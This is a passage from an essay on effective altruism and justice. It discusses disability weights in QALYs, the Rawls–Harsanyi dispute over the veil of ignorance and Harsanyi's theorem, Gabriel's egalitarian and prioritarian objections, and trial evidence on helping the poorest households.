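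Singer is right that the moral argument doesn't need the larger number. *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (jefftk, 2023) identifies a more practical problem for donors, that no eye surgery charity had good enough evidence for its results. Effective altruists now more often compare what rich countries pay to save a life with what bednets cost, because someone persuaded by that comparison can buy bednets.

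### Whether the measures count disabled people for less

Some people also consider the guide-dog example ableist. Singer replied that if blindness were not a disadvantage, there would be no reason to provide guide dogs either, and that if it is one, sparing many people from it is better than helping one person cope. This is a reasonable defence of preventing blindness, but disabled people have a more serious objection to using QALYs and DALYs to decide whose lives to save.

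In 2008 the standard disability weight for blindness was 0.6. Suppose a blind patient and a sighted patient will both die without treatment, but would each live another 40 years with it. If researchers adjust those years for disability, saving the sighted patient is worth 40 healthy years and saving the blind patient only 16. A hospital that maximised the total would save two sighted people (80 years) rather than four blind people (64 years). The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because people who already have the misfortune of a disability also become less likely to receive life-saving treatment.

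Not every calculation has this result. If researchers count only the years death would take away, both patients' lives are worth 40 years. The blind patient's life counts for less only if they also subtract the years the patient will live with blindness. GiveWell's weights for preventing deaths vary with age but not with disability, so a blind child's life counts as much as a sighted child's in its bednet model.

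One reply is that the weight for blindness was too high. Persad notes in *Cost-Effectiveness in Animal Health* that such weights usually come from surveys of how people experience health problems, so they may depend on whom researchers ask. With a weight of 0.2, saving the blind patient would be worth 32 healthy years rather than 16, but preventing 40 years of blindness would be worth only 8, down from 24. As long as the same weight is used to calculate both values, raising the value of saving blind people's lives lowers the value of preventing blindness.

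The alternative is to count everyone's survival equally while still giving credit for preventing disability. If one treatment would save a patient's life but leave them blind, and another would save both their life and their sight, the first would count for 40 years and the second should count for more, because it is clearly better for the patient. But saving someone who was never at risk of blindness would still count for exactly 40, even though both people would end up alive and sighted. A defender can answer that equal treatment is a rule of fairness and doesn't measure how much each person benefits. On this view, the hospital should give a patient whichever treatment is better for them, but should not use differences in disability to decide which patients to save.

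Singer and several colleagues defended QALYs against Harris by asking what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be disabled. They argued that self-interested people in that position would want hospitals to produce as many healthy years as possible, because that would give each of them the best prospects. Rawls, by contrast, thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would refuse to risk ending up among those who lose.

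## Rawls's objection to summing welfare, and Harsanyi's reply

Singer and his colleagues defended QALYs by asking what people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. The economist John Harsanyi had asked a similar question in 1953, and answered that people would choose whatever made average wellbeing highest. A few years later Rawls took up this thought experiment, which he called the veil of ignorance, and used it against utilitarianism. He also objected to adding up wellbeing for a reason that does not depend on the veil.

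### From one person's choices to a society's

Having a bad tooth pulled hurts, but it is usually sensible because it spares the patient weeks of toothache. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) suggests that the most natural route to utilitarianism starts from such choices. If a person may balance their own losses against their gains, it seems that a society may do the same with the losses and gains of its members. Some utilitarians made this step by imagining an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were the spectator's own and satisfies them as fully as possible. Rawls objects that this treats many people as though they were one, and concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

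Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons. As an argument, it has three premises and two conclusions:

1. It is reasonable for a person to accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain because the same person has both.
2. When a society imposes a loss on one person so that others gain more, nobody has both.
3. So the reason that justifies trade-offs within a life does not justify trade-offs between lives.
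4. Utilitarians have no other justification for trade-offs between lives.
5. So utilitarians have not justified them.

The weak point is the fourth step. Rawls himself says that extending one person's reasoning to a whole society is the most natural way to reach utilitarianism, but not the only one. A utilitarian could start instead from the idea that everyone's wellbeing matters equally, so that it is worse for two people to be in pain than for one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguished compensating a person for a burden from outweighing the burden. Only a benefit to the same person can compensate them, but a benefit to someone else might still outweigh the burden and so be a good enough reason to impose it. A doctor can treat a child with a burst appendix before a child with a broken finger because the first needs help more, without thinking that the two are one person or that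 the second gains by waiting.

Parfit also questioned the first premise. He thought the connection between a person now and the same person decades later is a matter of degree, and less deep than most people believe. If so, the difference between trade-offs within a life and trade-offs between lives is smaller than Rawls supposed. This doesn't clearly favour utilitarianism, though, because someone persuaded by Parfit might instead conclude that it can be unfair to burden one's own distant future self.

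Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, complains that philosophers often make the charge but rarely argue for it. He divides it into two objections. The first is that harms and benefits to different people cannot be combined to work out how good an outcome is, and the second is that such combinations cannot settle what a person may or must do. Some people accept only the second, because they think that many deaths are worse than one but that nobody may kill one person to save many.

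In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell (2025) thinks that five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one, and that only views which accept this fully respect the separateness of persons. If each victim matters separately, each additional victim makes things worse. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks numbers never matter. But the harms in his example are equally severe, so it doesn't show that many small harms can outweigh a large one.

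Even someone who accepts the objection has to decide how to balance people's interests. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that adding up benefits while giving priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons. In *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation* (2020), he adds that separateness raises the question of how far to aggregate but doesn't settle it. He seems to be right, because Rawls's own difference principle also trades off people's interests. It can require a well-off group to accept less, without compensation, so that the worst-off group has more. Rawls therefore needs a separate argument for putting the worst-off group first.

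### Rawls's case for the difference principle

Rawls imagines people in the original position starting from equal shares of primary goods, since nobody there can expect more than an equal share and nobody has a reason to accept less. But some inequalities might leave everyone better off, for example by paying for training. Rawls assumes that the parties do not envy each other, so they would allow those inequalities. The people who gained least would have something like a veto over any others.

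To compare this result with utilitarianism, Rawls uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. He accepts that it is usually a bad rule. But he thinks it makes sense when three conditions hold together, and that the original position comes close to meeting all of them.

One condition is that the parties have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any particular position, because they don't know how rich their society is or how many of its members are poor. Another is that maximin guarantees a minimum satisfactory enough that the parties care little about getting more. Rawls argues that his two principles provide such a minimum by protecting everyone's basic liberties and giving the worst off a reasonable standard of living. The last condition is that the alternatives could turn out to be intolerable. Some people have thought that a utilitarian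 principle could justify slavery or serfdom if enough other people benefited.

Rawls also points out that the parties are making a permanent agreement. A gambler can plan to do whatever it takes to recover from a loss, but people who make an agreement in good faith must believe they could keep it however things turn out. A utilitarian principle might require some people to accept worse prospects for their whole lives because others would gain more, and Rawls doubts that anyone could honestly promise to do so. He calls this problem the strains of commitment. He adds that the least fortunate would find it harder to believe in their own worth if their society publicly followed such a principle.

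Suppose the parties must choose one of three societies, each with 100 members. The numbers measure wellbeing, and people's shares of primary goods follow the same order.

| Society | Level of 90 people | Level of the other 10 | Average | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 49 | 40 |
| C | 56 | 32 | 53.6 | 32 |

Maximin selects B. If 10 is the level of a serf and 40 is a decent life, B looks sensible, because choosing A risks serfdom for a gain of at most 20 units on top of a decent life. If 10 is a comfortable life, B is much harder to defend, because the worst outcome under A is no longer intolerable.

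### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi imagines someone choosing between societies, assuming an equal chance of being each member. In a society of *n* people with wellbeing levels *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *uₙ*, the chooser has a 1/*n* chance of each level. Their expected wellbeing is therefore (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ*)/*n*, which is the society's average wellbeing. In society A, this average is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55. A rational person who cared only about their own prospects would choose A, even though it carries a 10% risk of living at level 10.

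Harsanyi's argument supports maximising average wellbeing, not total wellbeing. The two principles can rank outcomes differently when population size varies. A million people at level 50 have a higher average than two million at level 30, but a lower total (50 million against 60 million). Rawls agrees that people in the original position would prefer the average principle, because they have no reason to increase the total for its own sake. Harsanyi's argument therefore doesn't support the total view, which some effective altruists rely on when they calculate how bad extinction would be.

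In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) criticises Rawls's maximin rule with an example about jobs. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so someone following maximin would take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Rawls could answer that his conditions for using maximin don't hold here, since the traveller knows roughly how rarely planes crash.

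Harsanyi also claims that maximin leads to sensible choices only when it roughly agrees with maximising expected utility. Rawls's own illustration of the rule fits this claim. He describes three decisions, each with three possible results in hundreds of dollars: (−7, 8, 12), (−8, 7, 14) and (5, 6, 8). Maximin selects the third because its worst result is a gain of $500. But someone who thought the three results equally likely would select it too, because its average gain is about $633, compared with $433 for each of the others.

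The two rules lead to very different choices between society A, where 99 people are at level 60 and one is at level 10, and society B, where everyone is at level 11. Under maximin, B is better, because the worst-off person has one more unit, even though each of the other 99 has 49 fewer. Rawls discusses a similar objection, that his principle could make a billion-dollar gain for the rich depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He replies that such choices don't arise in practice, because an open, competitive economy with equal liberties and fair opportunities ties the fortunes of different groups together. This makes the difference principle easier to accept as a guide for real societies, but it also makes the principle depend on an economic theory that could be false.

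### Whether the equal chances are justified

Rawls's main objection to Harsanyi is that the parties have no grounds for assuming they are equally likely to end up in each position, and so should not base a choice that affects their whole lives on that assumption.

Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid acting on probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between two bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you take, you act as though that result is at least 50% likely. Harsanyi argues that people who follow maximin likewise act as though they are almost certain to end up worst off, and that they have even less evidence for this than for equal chances. This is a strong objection to maximin taken alone, but it has less force against Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment, because those strains would remain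 a problem even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

Rawls also objects to the idea of an equal chance of being anyone. A monk and a stockbroker want different things, and each might regard the other's life as a failure. Harsanyi's chooser needs a standard for comparing the two lives from behind the veil, but has no aims of their own on which to base one. Harsanyi replies that the chooser should judge each life by the values of the person living it. Similarly, a college planning to serve a lot of fish should consider whether its students like fish, not whether the planner does. He thinks such comparisons are possible in principle because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so that anyone with your biology and history would have your tastes. This works well for a taste for fish, but it is less convincing for the monk's faith, which he does not regard as a taste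 he could have exchanged for another.

Rawls and Harsanyi are closer on the probabilities than they seem. Harsanyi says in a footnote that the equal chances can also express a purely moral principle, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. Rawls makes much the same point as a criticism when he says that assuming equal chances is an indirect way of stipulating the utilitarian conclusion. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that they disagree about morality, not about technical questions in decision theory. Rawls designed his veil to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal point of view. If Moehler is right, neither veil can neutrally prove the principle derived from it.

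### Harsanyi's theorem of 1955

In another argument, which doesn't need a veil of ignorance, Harsanyi tried to prove that wellbeing should be added up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all took this for granted in their arguments for utilitarianism.

His aggregation theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and it applies to a fixed group of people. In the version that Greaves gives in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, it has three assumptions:

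1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Anyone whose ranking follows expected utility theory can assign each outcome a number, called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that the lottery they rank higher always has the higher expected utility. The theorem shows that, given all three assumptions, the overall ranking must match the ranking by the sum of individuals' utilities, if each person's utility is suitably scaled.

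An example with two people, Ann and Bo, shows how the assumptions lead to addition. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides whether both have a utility of 10 or both have 2. In the second, it decides which of them has 10 and which has 2. Both lotteries give each person an even chance of 10 or 2, so they are equally good for each of them. By the third assumption, the lotteries are therefore equally good overall. Yet only the first lottery leaves Ann and Bo equal, so the assumptions give no weight to equality between them.

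A telic egalitarian would prefer the first lottery and so, as Greaves notes, has a principled reason to reject the third assumption. The assumption applies to people's prospects before the coin lands, while an egalitarian cares about how they end up. The assumption can still look harmless because it seems only to forbid ignoring what is good for people.

The theorem also doesn't show that everyone counts equally. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post, points out that its assumptions allow an overall ranking that counts Ann's utility twice. To reach utilitarianism, we must also assume equality. Harsanyi thought his other argument supplied this assumption, because someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Bo would give both people's interests the same weight.

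Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that the sum in the theorem might not be a sum of wellbeing. The theorem's utilities come from rankings of lotteries. Suppose a person's wellbeing could be 0, 25 or 100, and that 25 for certain is as good for them as an even chance of 0 or 100. The utility of 25 must then be halfway between the other two, so the three utilities could be 0, 5 and 10, the square roots of the wellbeing levels. Adding up everyone's utilities would then mean adding up the square roots of their wellbeing, which is what a prioritarian does.

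Harsanyi thought utilities did measure what matters, because they show how important different things are to people. In his example, a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about getting $1,000 as about losing $5. Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds, rejecting Sen and Weymark's assumption that wellbeing already has a precise scale, on which 100 is four times 25. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "wellbeing" did not refer to any one scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on it.

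Her defence makes the theorem more useful to utilitarians but their conclusion less distinctive. If nothing fixes the scale of wellbeing except how people's prospects compare, then "add up wellbeing" and "add up the square roots of wellbeing" could describe the same ranking.

### What people choose behind a laboratory veil

Rawls and Harsanyi both used reasoning to work out what people would choose. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer thought this was a mistake, because one person cannot foresee how a varied group would bargain. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested Rawls's predictions that such a group would agree unanimously and choose the difference principle.

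The three researchers put students in groups of five and taught them four principles for distributing income: the highest possible minimum income (Rawls's difference principle), the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. Each group discussed the principles and chose one without knowing which income each member would get. The researchers then applied the group's choice, assigned the incomes at random and paid the students accordingly. In the 44 groups they reported on that year, every group agreed on a principle. Thirty-five chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and none chose the difference principle.

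Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Wlodzimierz Okrasa then repeated the first experiments in Poland. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) compare the Polish and North American results in *Choosing Justice*. The Polish students also preferred a guaranteed minimum. Researchers in other countries have also found little support for the difference principle. In experiments on individual choices, Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) found that 13.7% of subjects followed it, and Stefan Traub and colleagues (2005) found that 9% did.

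These results count against Rawls's prediction, but the students were not in the situation he described. The worst they faced was a smaller payment at the end of an afternoon, so no alternative was intolerable and nobody had to live under the principle they agreed on. Rawls later became more open to a guaranteed minimum, writing in 1995 that he still preferred the difference principle but that it would also be reasonable to improve general wellbeing while guaranteeing everyone enough.

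The results also don't refute Harsanyi, because the students chose between incomes and he was writing about utility. Suppose the figures for societies A, B and C are incomes in thousands of dollars, and that every doubling of income is worth the same to a person, as GiveWell assumes. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone would then value A as much as a guaranteed income of about $50,000, B as much as $49,000 and C as much as $53,000. They would choose C, as would a group that wanted the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum of $30,000. Rawls similarly wrote that an average utilitarian who allowed for people's strong aversion to risk might come close to the difference principle on economic questions.

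In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) used the veil differently, to change how people think about particular dilemmas. They ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In the footbridge case, pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. Some participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six people. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of survival, and not pushing would give them one in six. These participants were later more likely to approve of pushing in the ordinary version of the case. The veil had a similar effect on a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars, and a real choice between giving money to a more effective and a less effective charity.

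The team ruled out several other explanations, including that participants were just calculating probabilities or taking someone else's perspective. Two later studies about allocating scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 414 and 1,276 participants, gave similar results. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people which policy they would want if they did not know whether they were younger or older. This made them more willing to save younger patients. Older participants, who had opposed favouring the young, came to support it.

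In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that these findings support consequentialism. The ventilator studies do show that the veil can reduce self-interested bias. But the footbridge experiment gave participants Harsanyi's equal chances, so it could not show whether his version of the veil is better than Rawls's. It also could not distinguish between their principles, because Rawls's difference principle would favour pushing too if someone applied his version for ties to the six people. That version compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst off, and so on. Somebody dies in either case, but only one person dies if the bystander pushes, so the second-worst-off person survives.

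### Choosing a charity from behind the veil

A donor can use the same reasoning. Suppose a gift could restore the sight of either two people or twenty other people. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 22 would want the donor to help the twenty, because that would give them a 91% chance of being able to see. The tie-breaking version of the difference principle also favors helping the twenty, because two people would then remain blind instead of twenty. So a donor can make this choice without being a utilitarian or deciding between Rawls and Harsanyi.

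The two approaches diverge when the worst-off person would gain least. Harsanyi imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. He thinks the difference principle would give it to the patient with cancer, which seems plainly wrong. Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for deciding how doctors should treat patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He argued that the same problem arises when a country divides its medical budget among hundreds of thousands of patients, and that no particular number of people could mark the point where one morality replaces another.

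Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't make that difference, but Rawls also held that different subjects need different principles, which is a better reason for the limit. A society's basic structure shapes people's prospects from birth, and they cannot easily leave it. A charity's choice of whom to treat doesn't have that kind of effect, even if the charity treats a million people. Rawls says in *A Theory of Justice* that his principles may not work for private associations. The national medical budget is a harder case for him, because a government sets it.

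The difference principle therefore doesn't tell a donor with $5,500 to look for the worst-off person in the world, or to avoid comparing charities by how many people they help. A donor could support Rawls's principles for their country's institutions and still buy bednets because they save the most lives for the money. But Rawls's limit doesn't give that donor a reason to add up benefits either. To choose between saving one child and giving small benefits to thousands of people, the donor needs some other principle.

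## Equality and priority for the worst off

A donor who compares charities by adding up benefits can still care about who receives the benefits. Gabriel thinks that effective altruists who hold the thick, broadly utilitarian version of the view don't care enough about this. He gives three imagined cases in which a donor who considers only total wellbeing makes a choice that many people find unjust.

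### Gabriel's three cases

In the Two Villages thought experiment, a donor can help two needy villages in different countries. The villagers do not know of each other and never will. One programme would split the money equally and do a great deal of good, while another would spend it all in one village and do slightly more. A welfare maximiser would choose the second. The usual practical arguments for equality don't apply, because the villagers who get nothing cannot resent or be dominated by people they have never heard of. Critics still think it unfair for a whole community to miss out because of its location, especially when the gain in total wellbeing is so small.

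In the Ultra-poverty example, everyone is extremely poor, but some are worse off than others. One programme permanently lifts many literate men in towns out of poverty. Another works in rural areas with illiterate widows and disabled people, who need help more but gain less from it. A welfare maximiser would choose the first programme. Critics believe that the most urgent needs should come first, and Gabriel adds that donors who repeatedly make the maximiser's choice will systematically neglect the worst off.

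In Gabriel's Sweatshop example, dangerous factories have lifted many people out of poverty but have also killed some of their workers. Campaigners could use a donor's money to win new safety laws, but some jobs would be lost. Gabriel expects most effective altruists to refuse to fund the campaign even if they had no other use for the money, since MacAskill has argued that poor people are better off with sweatshops than without them. Critics reply that workers have a right to protection from deadly conditions, and that other people's higher incomes do not justify ignoring it. Gabriel thinks the workers' consent may not settle the matter, because they have only very bad options to choose from.

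However, a donor who stays out of the sweatshop dispute violates nobody's rights, since it is the factory owners who commit the violations. So a rule against violating rights, such as the one in MacAskill and Pummer's definition of effective altruism, doesn't require the donor to pay for the campaign. Critics must also argue that people should help stop others' violations even when total wellbeing would fall, and they must consider the people who would lose their jobs. Danaher (2016), in *Justice-Related Objections to Effective Altruism*, mentions a possible defence of the factories, that the right to subsistence outweighs the right to safe work. Gabriel, following the philosopher Henry Shue, rejects this defence because a person's subsistence isn't secure if the job that provides it might kill them.

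### The reply from effective altruists

Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) replied to Gabriel's paper in detail in *Effective altruism: an elucidation and a defence*. They deny that effective altruism is roughly utilitarianism applied to global health, and say Gabriel hasn't shown that the movement's recommendations depend on utilitarianism. Singer had made a similar point in the Boston Review, writing that there is "no party line" on whether justice has value in itself.

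This works well for the first two cases, because an effective altruist who values equality can fund both villages, and one who gives priority to the worst off can fund the widows. It helps less with Sweatshop, because MacAskill's definition ranks outcomes only by wellbeing.

Halstead and colleagues also say it is "reasonable to believe" that the Against Malaria Foundation does very well by egalitarian, prioritarian and sufficientarian standards. A reader on the movement's forum thought this too weak to persuade anyone who cares mainly about equality, because nobody had asked such people what they valued and then ranked charities accordingly. Another reader replied that the doctor and ethicist Ole Norheim was leading a project on setting fair priorities in health care. In the paper, Halstead and colleagues defend making a cautious claim when the evidence supports nothing stronger.

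Gabriel proposes three changes to how effective altruists work, one of which is to use equality and priority as tie-breakers when welfare estimates don't show which of two programmes does more good. He admits in a note that this would leave the verdicts in Two Villages and Ultra-poverty unchanged, because he stipulates that one programme in each case does more good. Real donors never know this, because estimates like GiveWell's are too uncertain to show that concentrating money in one village would do slightly more good than dividing it. In practice, a tie-breaker would therefore decide most cases like Two Villages.

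He also suggests a rights audit to check whether recommended programmes seriously harm anyone. The audit might stop a donor from funding something harmful, but it wouldn't lead a donor to support the sweatshop campaign, because doing nothing would pass the audit.

His most ambitious proposal is to give different advice to people with different values. Utilitarians would get the existing rankings, while egalitarians and prioritarians would get rankings weighted by who benefits. Advisers could then look for programmes that do well on every list. Danaher thinks the weights would be hard to choose, and egalitarians also face an older problem of whether equality should have any weight of its own.

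### The levelling-down objection

Suppose one person has 10 units of wellbeing and another has 18, and a disaster brings the second person down to 10. Nobody is better off and one person is much worse off, but the inequality is gone. If inequality is bad in itself, as telic egalitarians believe, the disaster was in one way a change for the better. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. He argued that telic egalitarians must also say that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way good, because it would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people.

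Few egalitarians think levelling down is good overall. One who valued outcomes as the sum minus *k* times the gap would score the original situation at 28 − 8*k* and the situation after the disaster at 20, so the disaster would make things worse overall if *k* is below 1. But Parfit objected that levelling down is not good in any way, so choosing a small *k* does not meet his objection.

Larry Temkin replies that the objection relies on an unstated assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people reject that assumption in other cases. They think it would be bad if the cruellest people had the happiest lives and the kindest had the most miserable, and they would see something good in ending this pattern even if nobody gained from it. Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on whether fairness between people can matter even when it benefits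 no one.

Many philosophers find Parfit's example convincing and become prioritarians, because prioritarianism keeps much of what attracted them to equality. Prioritarians see no reason to make a change that benefits nobody, but they still usually favour spreading benefits across people.

To illustrate this with Two Villages, suppose each village has 100 people, all at wellbeing level 4. Dividing the money would raise all 200 people to 6, a gain of 400 units, while concentrating it in one village would raise 100 people to 8.1, a gain of 410. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing levels would divide the money, because that adds about 90 to the total and concentrating it adds about 85. They would concentrate it only if that produced at least 10% more wellbeing than dividing it. A telic egalitarian might require an even larger gain, since they also think it is bad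 for one village to end up far ahead of the other. A third kind of critic, who objects only to letting geography decide who gets help, might be satisfied if the donor tossed a coin and gave everything to the winning village.

### How much priority

In symbols, a prioritarian ranks outcomes by

*f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*wₙ*),

where *w*₁ to *wₙ* are the wellbeing levels of the *n* people and *f* is a concave function, meaning one that rises ever more slowly.

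The choice of *f* matters a great deal in cases of ultra-poverty. Suppose the town programme would raise 100 men from level 4 to level 9, and the rural programme would raise 90 widows and disabled people from level 1 to level 5.

| How wellbeing counts | Gain from the town programme | Gain from the rural programme |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 500 | 360 |
| Each level raised to the power 0.8 | 277 | 236 |
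| Square root (power 0.5) | 100 | 111 |
| Natural logarithm | 81 | 145 |

Each row uses a different scale, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. A utilitarian funds the men, and so does a prioritarian who uses the power 0.8, but a prioritarian who uses square roots funds the widows and disabled people. The two programmes tie at a power of about 0.62. With square roots, a small benefit to a person at level 1 counts twice as much as the same benefit to a person at level 4, compared with only about 1.3 times as much at the power 0.8.

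So telling an effective altruist to "give priority to the worst off" doesn't settle Gabriel's case. A prioritarian who used square roots would also switch back to the men if the rural programme could reach only 80 people. A commenter in the forum thread *Iason Gabriel writes what's wrong with effective altruism* points out that however concave the function is, someone can construct a case in which the poorest are still passed over. Only a rule like maximin, which puts the worst off first however large the benefits to others would be, avoids this.

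Priority in this sense also doesn't depend on desert. A prioritarian gives two people at level 1 the same weight, even if one gambled away a fortune and the other is poor through no fault of their own. Danaher introduces priority by saying that the gambler deserves help less, which may be true but is a different view.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a separate problem for prioritarians in 2009. Suppose a patient has an even chance of ending up at well-being level 4 or level 16. Drug A would raise her from 4 to 9 in the bad case and do nothing in the good one. Drug B would raise her from 16 to 22 in the good case and do nothing in the bad one. Drug B has the larger expected benefit for her (3 units against 2.5), but drug A adds more to the expected square root of her well-being (0.5 against about 0.35). A doctor who maximizes the expected square root would give her drug A, even though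 it is worse for her in expectation and nobody else is affected. A prioritarian can reply that protecting her from a very bad life matters more, but then it is harder to say for whose sake the doctor is overriding her interests.

Bednets do well under prioritarianism if the formula applies to whole lives. Suppose that each year of a modest life is worth 1 unit, and that a net allows a child to live to 64 instead of dying at 4. The square root of the child's lifetime wellbeing rises from 2 to 8, a gain of 6. Giving the same 60 units to someone who already has 64 raises the square root by only about 3.1. People who die in early childhood are among the worst off on this measure, which supports what Halstead and colleagues say about the Against Malaria Foundation. Gabriel accepts much the same point in a note and credits it to Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy. The argument is weaker for prioritarians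 who look at how badly off people are now, because a healthy child who will catch malaria next year may not be badly off yet.

### Are the poorest harder to help?

Ultra-poverty matters in practice only if the poorest people gain less from the same amount of money. Gabriel gives reasons to expect this. Very poor people often live in remote places, lack skills, face discrimination and suffer from chronic illness or disability, so helping them takes expensive programmes that deal with many problems at once.

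Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) tested part of this idea in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, using one-off gifts of about $1,000 to households in rural western Kenya. The money came from GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded. The researchers chose at random which of 653 villages would receive it, and every household with a thatched roof in those villages qualified. They surveyed households between 9 and 31 months after payments were due to begin. For 4,749 of them, they used machine learning to predict, from 16 facts such as household size, how much each household would consume per person without the money and how much the money would increase its total consumption.

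They then compared the half of households they predicted would be poorest with the half they predicted would gain most. Some households were in both groups. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the high-gain half, but the money increased consumption by 64% more in the high-gain half. Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households were less poor per person and gained more from the same gift, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. The poorest households were no more expensive to reach, since the gifts cost the same for every household, but they gained less from each dollar.

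A 64% difference in consumption is a smaller difference in wellbeing, because an extra dollar benefits a poorer household more. To allow for this, the researchers asked which half of the households a planner should choose if gains mattered more to those with less. If the planner had to choose one of the two groups, the poorest half was the better choice only under a strong preference for redistribution. A planner with that preference would consider a gain of about $36 for each of two equally poor people as good as a gain of $100 for one and nothing for the other. If the planner could pick any households, 41% to 64% of those chosen were outside the poorest half even under the strongest preference tested, depending on whether the researchers measured income, assets or consumption. In the version published in 2025, Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing households solely by poverty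 is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

Prioritarians should be careful with that phrase. The planner's preferences apply to money, so they combine two reasons for helping the poor: money benefits them more, and benefits to them matter more. A prioritarian who accepts both reasons needs a stronger preference for helping the poor than a utilitarian does, given the same data. The households in the study were also nearly all poor, and the area had little inequality within villages. The researchers warn that giving to those who gain most could deepen existing disadvantages, because widows' households and households with few working-age adults were among those that gained less. They suggest that such households may need longer or different help.

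The Bangladeshi organisation BRAC designed a programme of that kind. Its staff identify the poorest households in a village and give each one an asset such as goats or chickens, along with food or cash for some months, training, regular visits, and usually a savings account and health advice. *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised trials of this approach in six countries, with 10,495 households. The researchers surveyed people when the programme ended after about two years, and again a year later. Averaged over all the sites, the gains in consumption, assets and food security had declined very little by the last survey.

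| Country | Cost per household | Benefit per dollar spent | Yearly fading at which benefits would only equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $1,455 | $4.33 | 31.1% |
| Ethiopia | $4,157 | $2.60 | 10.3% |
| Pakistan | $5,962 | $1.79 | 5.0% |
| Peru | $5,742 | $1.46 | 2.6% |
| Ghana | $5,408 | $1.33 | 1.8% |
| Honduras | $3,090 | −$1.98 | Costs exceed benefits even without fading |

The costs are in dollars adjusted for local prices. In Honduras, most households received chickens, many of which died of disease. The benefits for every country are calculated on the assumption that gains in the third year last forever. In Ghana, costs would have exceeded benefits if the gains had faded by more than 1.8% a year, but in India the gains could have faded by up to 31% a year before this happened.

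These results show that very poor people can gain a lot from the right programme, but not that the poorest gain as much as others. Among the households in the trials, the programme raised the tenth percentile of assets by about 0.04 standard deviations and the ninetieth by about 0.36, so the gap widened. The people in Gabriel's case might not have qualified, because the Ethiopian programme required households to have at least one member who could work, and the Ghanaian one excluded households without a strong, able-bodied adult.

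A more recent trial in northern Uganda comes closer to Gabriel's case. Banks, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Disability-Inclusive Livelihoods and Household Economic Well-Being*, randomly assigned very poor households in four districts to a control group or to an adapted version of BRAC's programme that added health care and assistive devices. Three months after the programme ended, they surveyed households with at least one disabled member. According to a summary from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, the programme significantly raised household income, consumption and savings. Kipchumba (2026), in *Destigmatising Disabilities*, also found a substantial shift from casual labour to farming and small businesses. Three months is too short to tell whether the gains will last.

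On this evidence, Gabriel's premise holds for one-off cash gifts in one part of Kenya, and it may hold more widely. But the size of the gap depends on the programme. A donor who gives priority to the worst off has good reason to fund trials of programmes designed for disabled people and widows, since a cheaper way of helping them could remove the conflict.

### Promoting justice effectively

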